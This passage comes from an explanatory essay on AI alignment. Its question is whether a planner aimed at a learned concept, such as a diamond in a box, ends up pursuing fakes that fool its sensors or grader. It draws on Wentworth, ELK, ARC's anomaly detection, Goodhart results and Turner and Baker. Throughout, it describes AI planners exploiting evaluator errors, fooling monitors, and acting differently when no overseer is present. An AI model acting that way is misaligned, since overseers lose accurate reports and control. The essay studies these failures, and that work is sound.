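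Recovering the concept is harder here than after a simple relabelling, which a designer who knew A could undo in one step. The function that maps molecules to trees might be enormously long. In other cases there might be no workable translation.

Wentworth thinks real systems will be more convenient than the simulation. No practical network can keep track of every molecule, so it needs compact summaries. A tree's presence matters to things far away, but the exact positions of its molecules don't, because noise in between drowns out their effects. He calls a summary of what matters at a distance a natural abstraction. As evidence, he points to image networks in which a single neuron, or one direction across a few neurons, responds to trees, although nobody trained the networks to pick out trees.

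In 2020 Wentworth put the chance at about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would contain a similarly simple representation of human values. He gave about 10% to the whole path from there to an aligned AI. Part of the difference comes from the next step, in which engineers train a second system on human feedback and let it draw on the first system's concepts. The feedback must be good enough to pick out human values from the other concepts, yet noisy enough that the second system doesn't do better by modelling how the feedback was produced. Wentworth warns that feedback meeting both conditions may not exist. The human simulator raises the same difficulty, since it also models the source of the labels.

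The evidence is also stronger for some concepts than for others. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 post by someone working through the theory, criticizes Wentworth and his collaborator David for relying on examples such as dogs, trees and volumes of gas, and very rarely discussing concepts like friendship or loyalty. A diamond is closer to the dogs and trees, while "what the operator would want" is closer to friendship and loyalty.

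### Finding the operator's goal inside the model

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (Gillen and co-authors, 2022) proposes a design meant to avoid this problem. It combines a world model, trained only to predict observations, with a hand-written search over actions. The search scores sequences of latent states using a function that comes from a person, called the operator. The world model has to represent the operator in order to predict what happens around them.

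A program they call the Agentometer looks through the world model for processes that behave like agents, and a second program picks out the operator among them. The result is a probability distribution over the policies that the operator may be following. A further program, the Utiliscope, then works backwards from policy to goal. In its simplest form, it gives a candidate goal U a weight of

weight(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / p(U)

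Here K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U, and p(U) is the share of random policies that would score higher on U than the operator does. A goal gets a high weight if it is simple and the operator is unusually good at achieving it.

In the box example, this could separate goals that the camera can't. Suppose the operator refuses glass copies and pays for real stones. Perhaps one random policy in ten would do better than the operator at maximizing sparkle, and perhaps one in a thousand would do better at maximizing the number of diamonds. If both goals take equally long to describe, the diamond goal gets 100 times the weight of the sparkle goal.

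Relabelling still has an effect through K(U), because the length of the description depends on the model's latent variables, which it has to use. If they make "sparkle" ten bits shorter than "diamond", sparkle gains a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and ranks higher. Gillen and co-authors list a version of this among their objections, namely that a world model with concepts very unlike human ones, combined with a preference for simple goals, might lead the Utiliscope to strange results.

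They say they don't know, even in principle, how to identify all the computations in a neural network's world model. The Agentometer might also select chess programs or evolution over the operator, since these have simpler goals and may count as more intelligent by its measure. So far they have run the method only on a small example with a few possible goals, policies and environments. They expect the estimate of the operator's goal to improve as the world model improves. This resembles the defenders' hope, but it depends on first finding the operator in the model.

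### When nobody is there to disagree

Another difficulty with a goal such as "do what the overseer would approve of" is that the overseer may be absent when the system acts. Readers argued about this in 2024 under Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. In the post, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to natural abstraction, which he thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects. He gives Yudkowsky's side a 10–20% chance of being right. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth writes, an AI that cares about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "human", and might replace people with something that fits that version but needs fewer resources.

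Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he expects some overlap in purely predictive matters, such as electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's make-up, such as "easy to understand" and human values. Even he seems to consider diamonds one of the easier cases. One commenter, who had worked at MIRI, remembered him being fairly hopeful about matching concepts between humans and AIs, because ideas such as "the carbon atoms in a diamond" are stable.

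The longest exchange under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* concerns an imaginary AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. One commenter assumed that such a capable system could work out what people mean by their words. Another answered that it might never need to. It could do well in an exam, for example, by predicting which answers the grader will mark correct, without reasoning about what the questions mean.

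This makes little difference while an overseer is present, because the system observes the overseer's reactions and training corrects its errors in predicting them. When the system acts where nobody is watching, its prediction of whether the overseer would approve no longer corresponds to a real event. The system then relies on whatever internal quantity used to match the overseer's verdicts. One commenter suggested that this quantity might represent the sound waves in one part of a room, or the contents of a particular computer's memory, which carried the overseer's opinions only during training. Training doesn't penalise a wrong guess in these cases because there is no verdict to compare it with.

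This case goes further than the glass copy. Whether a stone is a diamond is a fact that someone could in principle check by opening the box, but a verdict that nobody gave can't be looked up anywhere.

The commenter who doubted that this was a serious problem pointed to standard practice, in which engineers test the trained model on held-out data, then adjust and retrain it until it does well. But in the box example, held-out data from the same source would contain more empty boxes and diamonds, so "sparkle" would get a perfect score. Adding glass copies to the test would expose the error, so held-out tests do catch failures that someone thinks to include. Someone replied in the thread that no test can reproduce the overseer's absence, because a test needs someone to supply the right answer. This is somewhat too strong, since an overseer could later review recordings of unsupervised behaviour,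 though the review would cover only what the overseer can understand from the recordings.

The doubter also expected training on human language to help, because a system that learns from huge amounts of English needs a reliable translation between its internal concepts and English words, and predicting text constantly trains that translation. Such training probably gives the model a concept of "diamond" that excludes glass, since people write a good deal about fakes, but it doesn't connect the planner's readout to that concept. Text also records what people believed, including their errors, so an accurate model of what guards write will predict "the diamond is safe" from a guard who has been fooled. Item 20 of MIRI's list makes the general point that the best predictor of human answers also predicts the systematic mistakes in them.

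Finally, the doubter argued that a preference for simple models should lead to concepts like those of an English speaker. The other side had already argued that a model with enough capacity would become more accurate by replacing rough concepts such as "belief" and "intent" with more detailed physics, but the doubter thought this problem would arise very late, if at all. Christiano and colleagues had considered a similar preference for simple reporters. That preference favours the direct translator at first, because a human simulator has to include a whole model of human reasoning. As the predictor's concepts move from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields, the translation grows longer while the human simulator stays the same size, and eventually the preference favours the simulator.

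The simplicity of a readout also depends on how the latent state is arranged. When the state of the box is (d, g), "diamond" is a single number and "sparkle" is a sum, but after the relabelling "sparkle" is the single number and "diamond" is a subtraction. Both arrangements predict equally well, so a preference for simple readouts picks out the diamond only if something other than prediction error has favoured the first arrangement.

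## Whether a concept's other uses in prediction expose its errors

The box in the glass example had one camera, which detected only sparkle. A world model uses most concepts for more than one prediction. A variable for diamonds can help predict what a stone weighs, what will scratch it and what a jeweller will pay for it, and a glass copy would contradict several of those predictions. This suggests a middle view, that training corrects a concept as far as other predictions depend on it. A variable used for only one prediction can be wrong in every other respect without adding to prediction error, but an error should show up somewhere if the variable is used for fifty.

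### Information that survives at a distance

Wentworth's account of natural abstractions gives the middle view its main support. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) illustrates the account with a box of gas. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, an observer can predict nothing about the gas beyond what follows from its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. The collisions limit humans, aliens and superintelligences alike, so any of them would do well to track those three quantities.

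Wentworth makes a similar argument about trees. In the comments under *Alignment By Default*, a reader suggested that an AI might represent a tree in some slightly non-human way, such as "green mass". Wentworth replied that the AI would then either predict badly in autumn and winter or need extra computation to model trees separately in those seasons. It would also have no reason to apply a new fact about green trees to bare ones. A wrong boundary around a concept therefore shows up as worse predictions or a larger model, provided the data include winters.

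Another commenter suspected that image networks had learned only what trees look like, and that "tree" might not be a natural concept for a system that received sounds or the positions of atoms. Wentworth replied that information that travels far usually travels through many channels, because noise easily wipes out anything carried by only one. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of this research programme, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right way to describe them mathematically. The middle view needs something like this redundancy. If a diamond affects many observations, a variable that tracks something else will disagree with some of them.

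The number of channels in the training data therefore matters a great deal. Wentworth's rough check for whether a concept is natural is whether people can grasp it from a few examples without a definition. Someone who sees five pictures of trees can pick the trees out of five more pictures. But someone who sees five photographs of diamonds will probably pick out cut glass as well. "Sparkling stone" is the easy concept to learn from photographs alone, and "diamond" becomes the better one only when the data include what happens to the stones afterwards.

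Even if the world's structure makes a concept natural to use, a network might not store it in a convenient form. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, Wentworth described abstraction as mostly a matter of how the world is structured. It is a further claim that training selects systems whose internal organisation reflects this structure. According to his 2025 update, the mathematics he has developed establishes a lot about which information a system must pass around, but much less about how the system represents it. He calls the study of how networks represent this information "wide open".

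### Wentworth's estimates

In 2020, Wentworth estimated a roughly 70% chance that predictive training would yield a simple representation of human values. He had two main doubts. He was unsure how to treat properties of natural abstractions, and values are properties of people in roughly the way that branching patterns are properties of trees. He also thought that natural abstraction might be the wrong way to think about the problem. If the simple representation did exist, he gave a 10–20% chance that training on human feedback would produce an aligned system. The two estimates multiply to 7–14%, consistent with his overall figure of about 10%.

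Wentworth later raised the 70% to at least 85%, but for a narrower claim. He explained that the original number was meant to cover both the natural abstraction hypothesis and the naturalness of the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He was less sure that the values themselves are natural, because they differ across cultures much more than people's ideas of trees do. The revised estimate is therefore encouraging for a planner aimed at diamonds, but less relevant to one aimed at what people want. Wentworth thinks a great deal depends on the hypothesis, and writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that a 99% probability of doom would seem reasonable to him if natural abstraction basically failed.

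### What a scratch test costs the wrong concept

The box example can show how a second use of a concept exposes an error. Suppose this time that the model has a single variable for anything that sparkles, and that only diamonds have sparkled in the training data. The model uses the variable to predict two observations, each with probability 0.99. One is that the camera will record a sparkle. The other is that a scratch test, in which someone drags a quartz point across the stone, will leave no mark.

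The planner makes a glass copy, and the camera records the sparkle that the model predicted, with a loss of 0.01 nats. Then someone runs the scratch test, and the quartz leaves a line on the glass. The model gave this result a probability of 0.01, so the loss is about 4.6 nats. A single failure might be chance, since the model predicts that one diamond in a hundred will fail. After several glass copies fail, chance is no longer a good explanation, and training has to change something in the model.

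It has more than one way to do so. Suppose that half of the stones tested are glass, and that the test gives the right result 99 times in 100 for both materials:

| Predicted chance of passing the test | Average loss per test (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 for anything that sparkles | 2.31 |
| 0.5 for anything that sparkles | 0.69 |
| 0.99 for diamonds, 0.01 for glass | 0.06 |

Lowering the prediction to 0.5 removes most of the loss without teaching the model any difference between diamond and glass. To get from 0.69 to 0.06, the model has to tell the two apart before the test. It can do that here because it has a record of how each stone was made. Without such a record, representing the difference would still lower the model's loss if stones were tested repeatedly. Two tests on the same stone nearly always agree, so inferring the material from one result would cut the loss on the next from 0.69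 to about 0.10.

The strength of this pressure depends on how often anyone runs the test. If the data contain one scratch test for every thousand camera recordings, telling diamond from glass reduces the loss by about 0.0006 nats per recording. A network with limited capacity might reduce its loss more by modelling the lighting. The middle view is therefore strongest for properties that come up all the time, and much weaker for a property that matters only in a rare inspection.

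### Where the correction goes

Once the model has to distinguish diamonds from glass to predict the scratch tests, it needs at least two variables. It could narrow the old variable to diamonds, add a new one for glass, and predict sparkle from either. Or it could leave the old variable covering both, add one for glass, and use the new one only to correct its predictions about hardness. Both arrangements encode the same information, so they make the same predictions and have the same loss.

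The two models affect the planner very differently. In the narrowed model, a readout fixed on the old variable scores a planned glass copy at 0. In the model with the correction added on, the copy still scores 0.99, and the planner keeps making copies that it correctly predicts will fail the scratch test.

Prediction error doesn't favor either repair, but the path that training takes might. If the old variable is used in twenty predictions and glass differs from diamond in only one of them, the smaller repair is to correct that prediction and leave the variable tracking sparkle. If glass differs in nineteen, the smaller repair is to narrow the variable to exclude glass and correct the prediction of sparkle. So a concept with many uses has a better chance of keeping its intended meaning, provided that fakes differ from the real thing in most of those uses and the data show the differences.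 This counting argument is only a guess about gradient descent, which changes all the weights at once and need not find the repair that a person would call smallest.

The scratch tests help more dependably when a designer can refit the readout, because the latent state now contains the distinction. In the comments on *Alignment By Default*, Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of alignment, made the general point that human values take fewer labels to learn if they are simpler to express through features a system has already learned from unlabelled data than through the raw data. In the box, a few stones labelled after a scratch test could pick out "diamond" from the two variables. But the designer has to notice that these labels are needed and find fakes to label.

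### Whether the planner would run the test

A planner with a "sparkle" readout has no reason to run a scratch test, since the result wouldn't change how much the stone sparkles. The test takes time and might leave a visible mark, so a planner that penalizes either will avoid it.

A better readout changes this less than one might expect. Suppose that the readout is the model's probability that the stone is a diamond, currently 0.99, and that the model knows the test to be 99% accurate. It expects the stone to pass with probability 0.9802, after which the readout would be about 0.9999. If the stone fails, the readout drops to 0.5. The average over both results is

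0.9802 × 0.9999 + 0.0198 × 0.5 ≈ 0.99

which is where it started. A test can raise the expected score only if the planner would act on the result. If it would swap a failed stone for another one rated at 0.99, the gain is 0.0198 × 0.49, or just under 0.01. Even a small cost of testing outweighs that. The planner's confidence is what makes the test look worthless, so a planner that is confidently wrong has the least reason to check.

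Some checks happen unplanned, as when the ice on the pedestal melted, but others have to come from people or from exploration. The exploration data in Ross and Bagnell's method could include scratch tests, but their guarantee only requires those data to cover what a good policy would do. That may not include scratch tests, because an honest expert who mines diamonds and puts them in boxes may never have a reason to scratch one.

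### Several concepts that fit the same data

Commenters on *Alignment By Default* raised a problem that remains even when every concept in the model is accurate. Donald Hobson pointed out that, in the training environment, human values might correlate strongly with dopamine levels, the curve of people's lips when they smile, and how often someone presses the reward button. Money in the bank might also correlate with them. Labelled examples would narrow the target to this group but would not single out human values within it, and a powerful search aimed at the wrong member could fill the universe with tiny smiley faces.

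Having many uses doesn't help here, because the rival concepts are useful for prediction too. "Smile" helps to predict photographs, conversations and the behaviour of shop assistants. If a variable for smiles wrongly responded to grimaces, training would make it track smiles more accurately, but wouldn't bring it any closer to tracking happiness.

Hobson also doubted the evidence from image networks. He suggested that the neuron researchers had labelled "tree" might respond to green things, while the network's real knowledge of trees was spread out in a more complicated form. Wentworth first answered that the network had learned to generate pictures while a second network learned to tell them from real ones, and that the second network would soon have exploited anything as crude as "green things". Hobson replied that this showed only that the concept was somewhere in the network, not that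 it was in the neuron the researchers had chosen, which Wentworth called plausible.

Wentworth and Hobson's disagreement about boundaries is harder to settle. Wentworth compared concepts to clusters in a scatter of points. Individual points may be hard to assign, but the centre and spread of each bell-shaped cluster have exact values. Hobson agreed that enough data would recover such clusters, but he gave the example of points that fall evenly over an L shape. The L could be a tall rectangle with a short one beside its foot, or a wide rectangle with a short one on top. Both descriptions fit every point, so no amount of data favours either. Hobson predicted that two networks with different training data, and ideally different designs, would often disagree about how far a borderline case, such as a plastic Christmas tree, counts as a tree.

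Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, described the patterns that systems learn as "a joint property of the world and an inductive bias" in his comment on *Alignment By Default*. An inductive bias is a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. Brains, and to a lesser degree image networks, tend to learn patterns that recur, occupy one region of space and time, and consist of smaller patterns close together. Byrnes expects future systems to share these preferences because they are useful, and he thinks different learners' concepts may well overlap a good deal.

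He also treated naturalness as a matter of degree. People can form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", but they rarely would. If a stranger who doesn't speak your language points at two power outlets, you think of power outlets, not places to keep a screwdriver away from. A few labels could similarly guide a learner to the intended concept if it is among the first the learner would try. Byrnes doubted that "human values" qualifies. If the phrase means what an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, he wouldn't recognise ten examples of it. If it means what people ordinarily use it to mean, a language model will contain the concept, but it is too muddled and contradictory to maximise. He thought Wentworth's 10% estimate was much too high without further work, including ways to detect when a concept breaks down in unfamiliar situations.

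A reader of the 2025 update raised a related objection, that some concepts depend on the kind of mind that holds them. "Love" and "humor" may come more naturally to humans than to an AI built differently. Wentworth can answer that physics determines how a gas can be summarised, but no comparable physics determines what counts as funny.

Chris Leong argued that a good predictor would contain several concepts of what various groups *say* about values, and that feedback based on what people say would match one of these concepts better than it matched the values themselves. Wentworth agreed, replying that this was exactly why he expected the plan to fail even if natural abstraction held, and that his 10–20% estimate basically came from this problem.

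### Looking for the reason behind the readings

Adding sensors would extend the protection the middle view describes, because a fake would have to satisfy more predictions. For the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues considered using many cameras that watch one another. They thought this was worth doing but were not satisfied with it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all the sensors together. They also disliked having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that was supposed to guard it.

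"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) poses the problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred about events off camera. The model might track what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator would search the points for the diamond and report the matching place. As before, training may produce the human simulator instead.

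One response is to compare two worlds that look the same on camera, one in which the diamond is safe and another in which a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answer in both. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which also published the 2021 report, gives an honourable mention to a strategy that rewards reporters for being sensitive to what is actually happening. But a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers with an irrelevant difference between the worlds, such as the thief's shoe size.

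The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then tried to define the concept by the *reason* that several observations go together. Its paper *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps when nothing is in its way. Some scientists who know none of this have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. B fires exactly 100 steps after A on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times the rate of about 0.0001% expected if the two were independent. The scientists guess that an object is travelling from A to B and call it a glider.

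The scientists train a model that reproduces the readings, including the excess, and look inside it for an explanation. Treating every cell as independent doesn't explain the excess, so a better explanation adds that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance and then travel undisturbed past both sensors. By ARC's rough calculation, this gives a rate of about 0.004%, which is well below the true rate but forty times what independence predicts. The scientists can then check, for any new pair of readings, whether those events took place in the model. If no glider appeared, or something blocked it, the readings had another cause.

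Other patterns can occasionally produce the same readings. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and another pattern, the acorn, accounts for the rest. The scientists accept any explanation that covers at least 99.9% of the correlation in the training data, so an explanation that leaves out acorns is acceptable. They flag a new case if even one acceptable explanation fails to cover it, so they always flag acorns.

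In the box example, sparkle and hardness go together in training because the stones are diamonds. Suppose the planner makes a glass copy and rigs the scratch test. Both readings match a diamond's, and the model predicts them correctly, so the loss stays low. But the link between sparkle and hardness in the training data can be explained without rigged tests, and that explanation doesn't cover the new case. ARC's method would flag this case even though no prediction had failed.

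The method can also flag things it shouldn't. A glider gun is a pattern that emits a stream of gliders. These are real gliders, but they form in a way the training data never showed, so the explanation doesn't cover them. ARC suggested looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, which would be the glider in flight, however it arose, but was "just not sure if it will work". Every new case would also look suspicious if one could split explanations freely. Given a feature of the new case that was rare in training, such as one particular cell being live, one could keep only the half of the explanation that applies when the cell is dead. That half still covers nearly all the training data but not the new case. ARC hoped that a suitable formal definition of explanation would rule out such splitting.

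Defining a concept by its usual cause can also change what it includes. ARC considered an AI told to put a strawberry on a plate. Under ARC's method, a laboratory imitation wouldn't count, and neither would an atom-for-atom replica, because its properties would occur together as a result of a copying machine. ARC came to think it was correct to exclude the replica, comparing the case to a person who asks for transport and doesn't want to be killed and replaced by a perfect copy. Such exclusions are less appealing for diamonds. If all the diamonds in training came from mines, the method would presumably reject a laboratory-grown one, which many buyers would accept.

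### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the general method mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies it to the vault, to separate predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay. The method needs a precise account of what it means to explain a model's behaviour, and most of ARC's later effort has gone into developing one.

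In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its research around a more concrete goal, outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). Its researchers try to estimate a network's average output from its weights, more efficiently than by running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. They have an algorithm that does this for simple networks, on average over random settings of the weights. Trained networks are harder, because training puts structure into the weights that such an estimate would miss. ARC hopes to record that structure as training adds it.

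Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan and "mostly on the back burner", according to ARC researcher Michael Winer in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Winer writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, though many colleagues still think it possible. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, examines the difficulties in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, a series of posts that ARC recommends on its site. The glider method therefore remains a proposal, and ARC has not shown that it can find a concept such as "diamond" in a trained network.

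Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. But ARC could search for explanations by gradient descent only if finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he puts the chance of that below 50%. He still expects explanations to help define training losses in terms of the causes of what a system observes, as in the glider example. ARC has done little work on this recently because he thinks the main obstacle will probably be finding the explanations.

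## Whether the search favours plans on which the concept is wrong

Suppose the SmartVault's concept of a diamond is right about 9,999 plans in every 10,000, but scores the remaining plan higher than any plan it is right about. A planner that chose plans at random would pick a misjudged plan once in 10,000 tries. A planner that samples 100 plans and takes the highest scorer picks a misjudged plan about once in 100 tries, because it does so whenever the sample contains one. With 10,000 sampled plans, it picks a misjudged plan 63% of the time, and with 100,000, almost every time.

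The concept is equally accurate in all of these cases. In the box example, the planner compared only two plans, one of which involved the glass copy. A planner that generates its own plans must first find the fake, so the danger depends on how many plans it compares and how much the concept overrates the worst of them.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know a mild form of this problem as the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several options and always takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, that person should expect the chosen option to turn out worse than estimated, because an option often ranks first partly because its value was overestimated.

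The simplest case is one in which all the plans are equally good and each score is the plan's true value plus random noise. If the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 on average with three plans and by 1.54 with ten. For larger numbers of plans, n, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the formula

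expected overestimate ≈ (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴

The average overestimate is about 3.2 for 1,000 plans and 4.9 for a million, so it grows very slowly. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper limit of √(2 ln n) for n plans, so an average overestimate of 10 would take more than 5 × 10²¹ plans.

The optimizer's curse doesn't require normally distributed noise. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves this by comparing the winner, the plan with the highest score, with the plan that is truly best. The winner's score is at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Since the best plan's overestimate is zero on average, the winner's is at least zero on average.

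When all the plans are equally good, the planner loses nothing whichever one it chooses. When they differ a lot, the noise rarely changes its choice. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three plans with evenly spaced true values. If neighbouring plans are one standard deviation of the noise apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the planner chooses the best plan 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

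An error that raises every plan's score equally also does little harm, because it leaves the plans in the same order. A "sparkle" readout can change the order because it overrates glass copies but not real diamonds.

In a more realistic case, plans vary in true value and the scores are noisy too. *Sampling with Costs* (Skufca and ben-Avraham, 2015) works this out for normal distributions. If true values have standard deviation a and errors have standard deviation b, the best-scoring plan's expected true value is its score times a²/(a² + b²), with both measured relative to the average plan. With a = b = 1, the best-scoring of 1,000 plans has an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3. For the best-scoring of a million plans, the averages are about 6.9 and 3.4. The longer search finds a better plan on average, but that plan's score also overstates its value by more.

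Smith and Winkler recommend distrusting high estimates and moving them towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the example above, that means halving every score. This corrects the planner's estimate for the plan it chooses, but it still chooses the same plan because the order of the scores is unchanged. The remedy changes the choice only if the planner has information that some scores are less reliable than others. To lower the glass copy's score by more than the rest, it would need information that its readout is unreliable about glass.

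### When errors have heavy tails

Longer searches still help in that example because extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. Skufca and ben-Avraham also consider a heavy-tailed distribution, where extreme errors are more common. The probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x^α, and the largest of n draws grows like n^(1/α). With α = 2, going from 1,000 plans to a million makes the largest error about 32 times as big, compared with 1.5 times for normal noise.

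Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model a plan's score as its true value plus an independent error, and keep only plans that score above a threshold. They prove that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the surviving plans approaches the average over all plans, which is no better than choosing at random. This happens because very high scores almost always come from enormous errors. If the error is light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the surviving plans instead rises without limit.

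These results make precise Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They find that which form applies depends on the tail of the error's distribution.

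The assumption that value and error are independent doesn't fit a wrong concept. The "sparkle" readout is correct about diamonds and wrong about glass, so its error is largest when there is no diamond. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. They find that if value and error are both normal and value varies more than error, harder selection still increases the true value. But they also construct a case in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be large where the true value is small. In one version, plans chosen at random have an average value of 1, while plans that score above 20 average only about 0.0025.

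There is little evidence on real errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks trained to score the text that language models produce. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too, although one test was ambiguous. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of true value. A network that scores text also may not behave like a concept inside a world model.

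They also note that a score with an upper limit can't produce the heavy-tailed failure. A readout that gives the probability of a diamond can't exceed 1, so it has such a limit. In the box example, though, an error of less than 1 was enough to put the glass copy, at 0.99, ahead of mining, at 0.5. With a readout of this kind, the size of the errors matters less than whether any overrated plan outscores the best accurately scored one, and whether the search finds that overrated plan.

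### How widely the search ranges

A planner that can take ten different actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ plans to choose from. Sampling a few thousand plans near familiar behaviour will probably miss one that needs 20 unusual moves in a row. A search that follows the slope of the score can find such a plan without trying most of the others. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out that nothing in the score keeps this search close to the training data. Engineers can narrow the search, as Assran and colleagues did by capping each move of their robot arm.

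Experiments on prediction errors have had mixed results. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found that searching for longer made plans fail more often on some tasks. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no evidence that a stronger optimiser exploited the model more than a sampling planner did.

### Turner and Baker's case against full maximisation

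In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing with Garrett Baker, argued that some common designs give a planner an incentive to fool its own evaluator. They describe an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. If the actor's only aim is a high score, a plan that fools the grader is as good as one that does the job, and better if it scores higher. The actor doesn't need to tamper with any equipment to do this. If the grader is a function that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor only needs to find a plan for which the estimate is too high.

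They illustrate this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about how she would rate his behaviour. At first he would act much the same either way. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her rating of any plan that puts her son near the teacher. If he cares about her ratings, then as he gets cleverer he works a little less and spends more time near the teacher. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that some strange sequence of scribbles on a blackboard makes his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of eight or nine.

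Turner and Baker give an example that closely resembles a planner aimed at a latent variable. They imagine an agent whose world model has a human-like concept of a diamond, and which rates plans by how strongly they activate that concept. If the agent considers every possible plan and picks the highest-rated one, it will look for whatever activates the concept most, which is likely to be an object that resembles a diamond only in the features the concept responds to. Wentworth's proposal to retarget a system's search would produce this kind of planner if the search were powerful enough and the concept imperfect.

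Turner and Baker don't think a simpler goal would help much. They expect a superintelligent planner to find ways to fool even a grader that scores plans on petting dogs or planting flowers. They haven't proved this, and it depends on the planner searching very widely. They accept that the optimiser's curse does little damage in ordinary life. Someone who compares three research projects while in a bad mood may choose the wrong one, but the error will be small.

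Turner and Baker also considered making the grader more capable as the actor improves. Judging a plan is usually easier than devising one, which seems to give the grader an advantage, but they think this advantage disappears when the actor knows how the grader works and designs its plans to exploit that.

### Values that steer the search

Turner's solution is to build an agent whose values guide its search, instead of one that searches for whatever its values rate most highly. He defines a value as an influence on decisions that is active in certain situations. A fondness for candy, for instance, might consist of thousands of small influences, such as reaching for candy when it is in view, planning to get some when hungry, and salivating at the word. Someone who stopped salivating at the word would still like candy. Such a value can be imperfect without leading to disaster, because no part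 of the person is searching for the input that would activate it most strongly.

He sketches an agent that starts with a plan to do nothing. A learned generator suggests a few changes, and the agent accepts one if it expects the change to lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. The agent can also predict the effects of its own thinking. If it expects that studying a plan closely would mislead it into rating the plan very highly and leave it with fewer diamonds, it doesn't study that plan.

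This protects the agent from mistakes it would recognise. But a commenter on Turner's argument pointed out that a wrong concept may not look wrong to the agent. The commenter imagined an AI whose target includes both diamonds and "liemonds", fakes that its concept counts as real. The AI can simulate other superintelligences that may be hostile, study how to make diamonds, or study how to make liemonds. It sees the danger of the simulation and avoids it. It then chooses liemonds because they take fewer resources to make and its values give it no reason to reject them.

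The glass copy is this kind of fake, so an agent that examined its own reasoning would find no error. Turner's method can help with such a fake only if the agent also has a better standard for checking the readout.

### Shah's and Byrnes's objections

Rohin Shah made a more general version of this objection. He thought giving an AI exactly the right values was as unrealistic as building a perfect grader. For example, a mother who tried to raise her son to value hard work might end up with a son who values difficult challenges. He would sign up for harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Shah argued that the conflict Turner and Baker describe would still exist, but between the AI and its designers instead of between two parts of the AI. The designers try to make the AI's values match their own, while the AI looks for plans that do well by the values it has.

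He gave the example of an AI that wants diamonds and discovers a cheaper way to make them that leaves impurities. Across fleets of factories, even a 0.001% saving is large, so the AI has reason to work out how much impurity its concept of a diamond allows. Another commenter replied that such an AI would want to protect its concept, and might look for savings that raised no doubt about what counts as a diamond. That would keep the concept from drifting, but it wouldn't correct a concept that was wrong from the start.

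Shah also thought that Turner's sketch looked much like an ordinary planner, since it keeps changing a plan to raise an estimate of how many diamonds will result. Turner answered that it matters where the suggested changes come from. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans because they have spent years pursuing different goals. Similarly, an agent trained by making diamonds would tend to think of ways to make diamonds, while one trained to get high grades would also think of ways to trick the grader. Turner admitted he had no exact definition of the difference between the two kinds of agent. Shah accepted most of these details but didn't think they changed the conclusion, and he remained unsure which design would cope better with errors.

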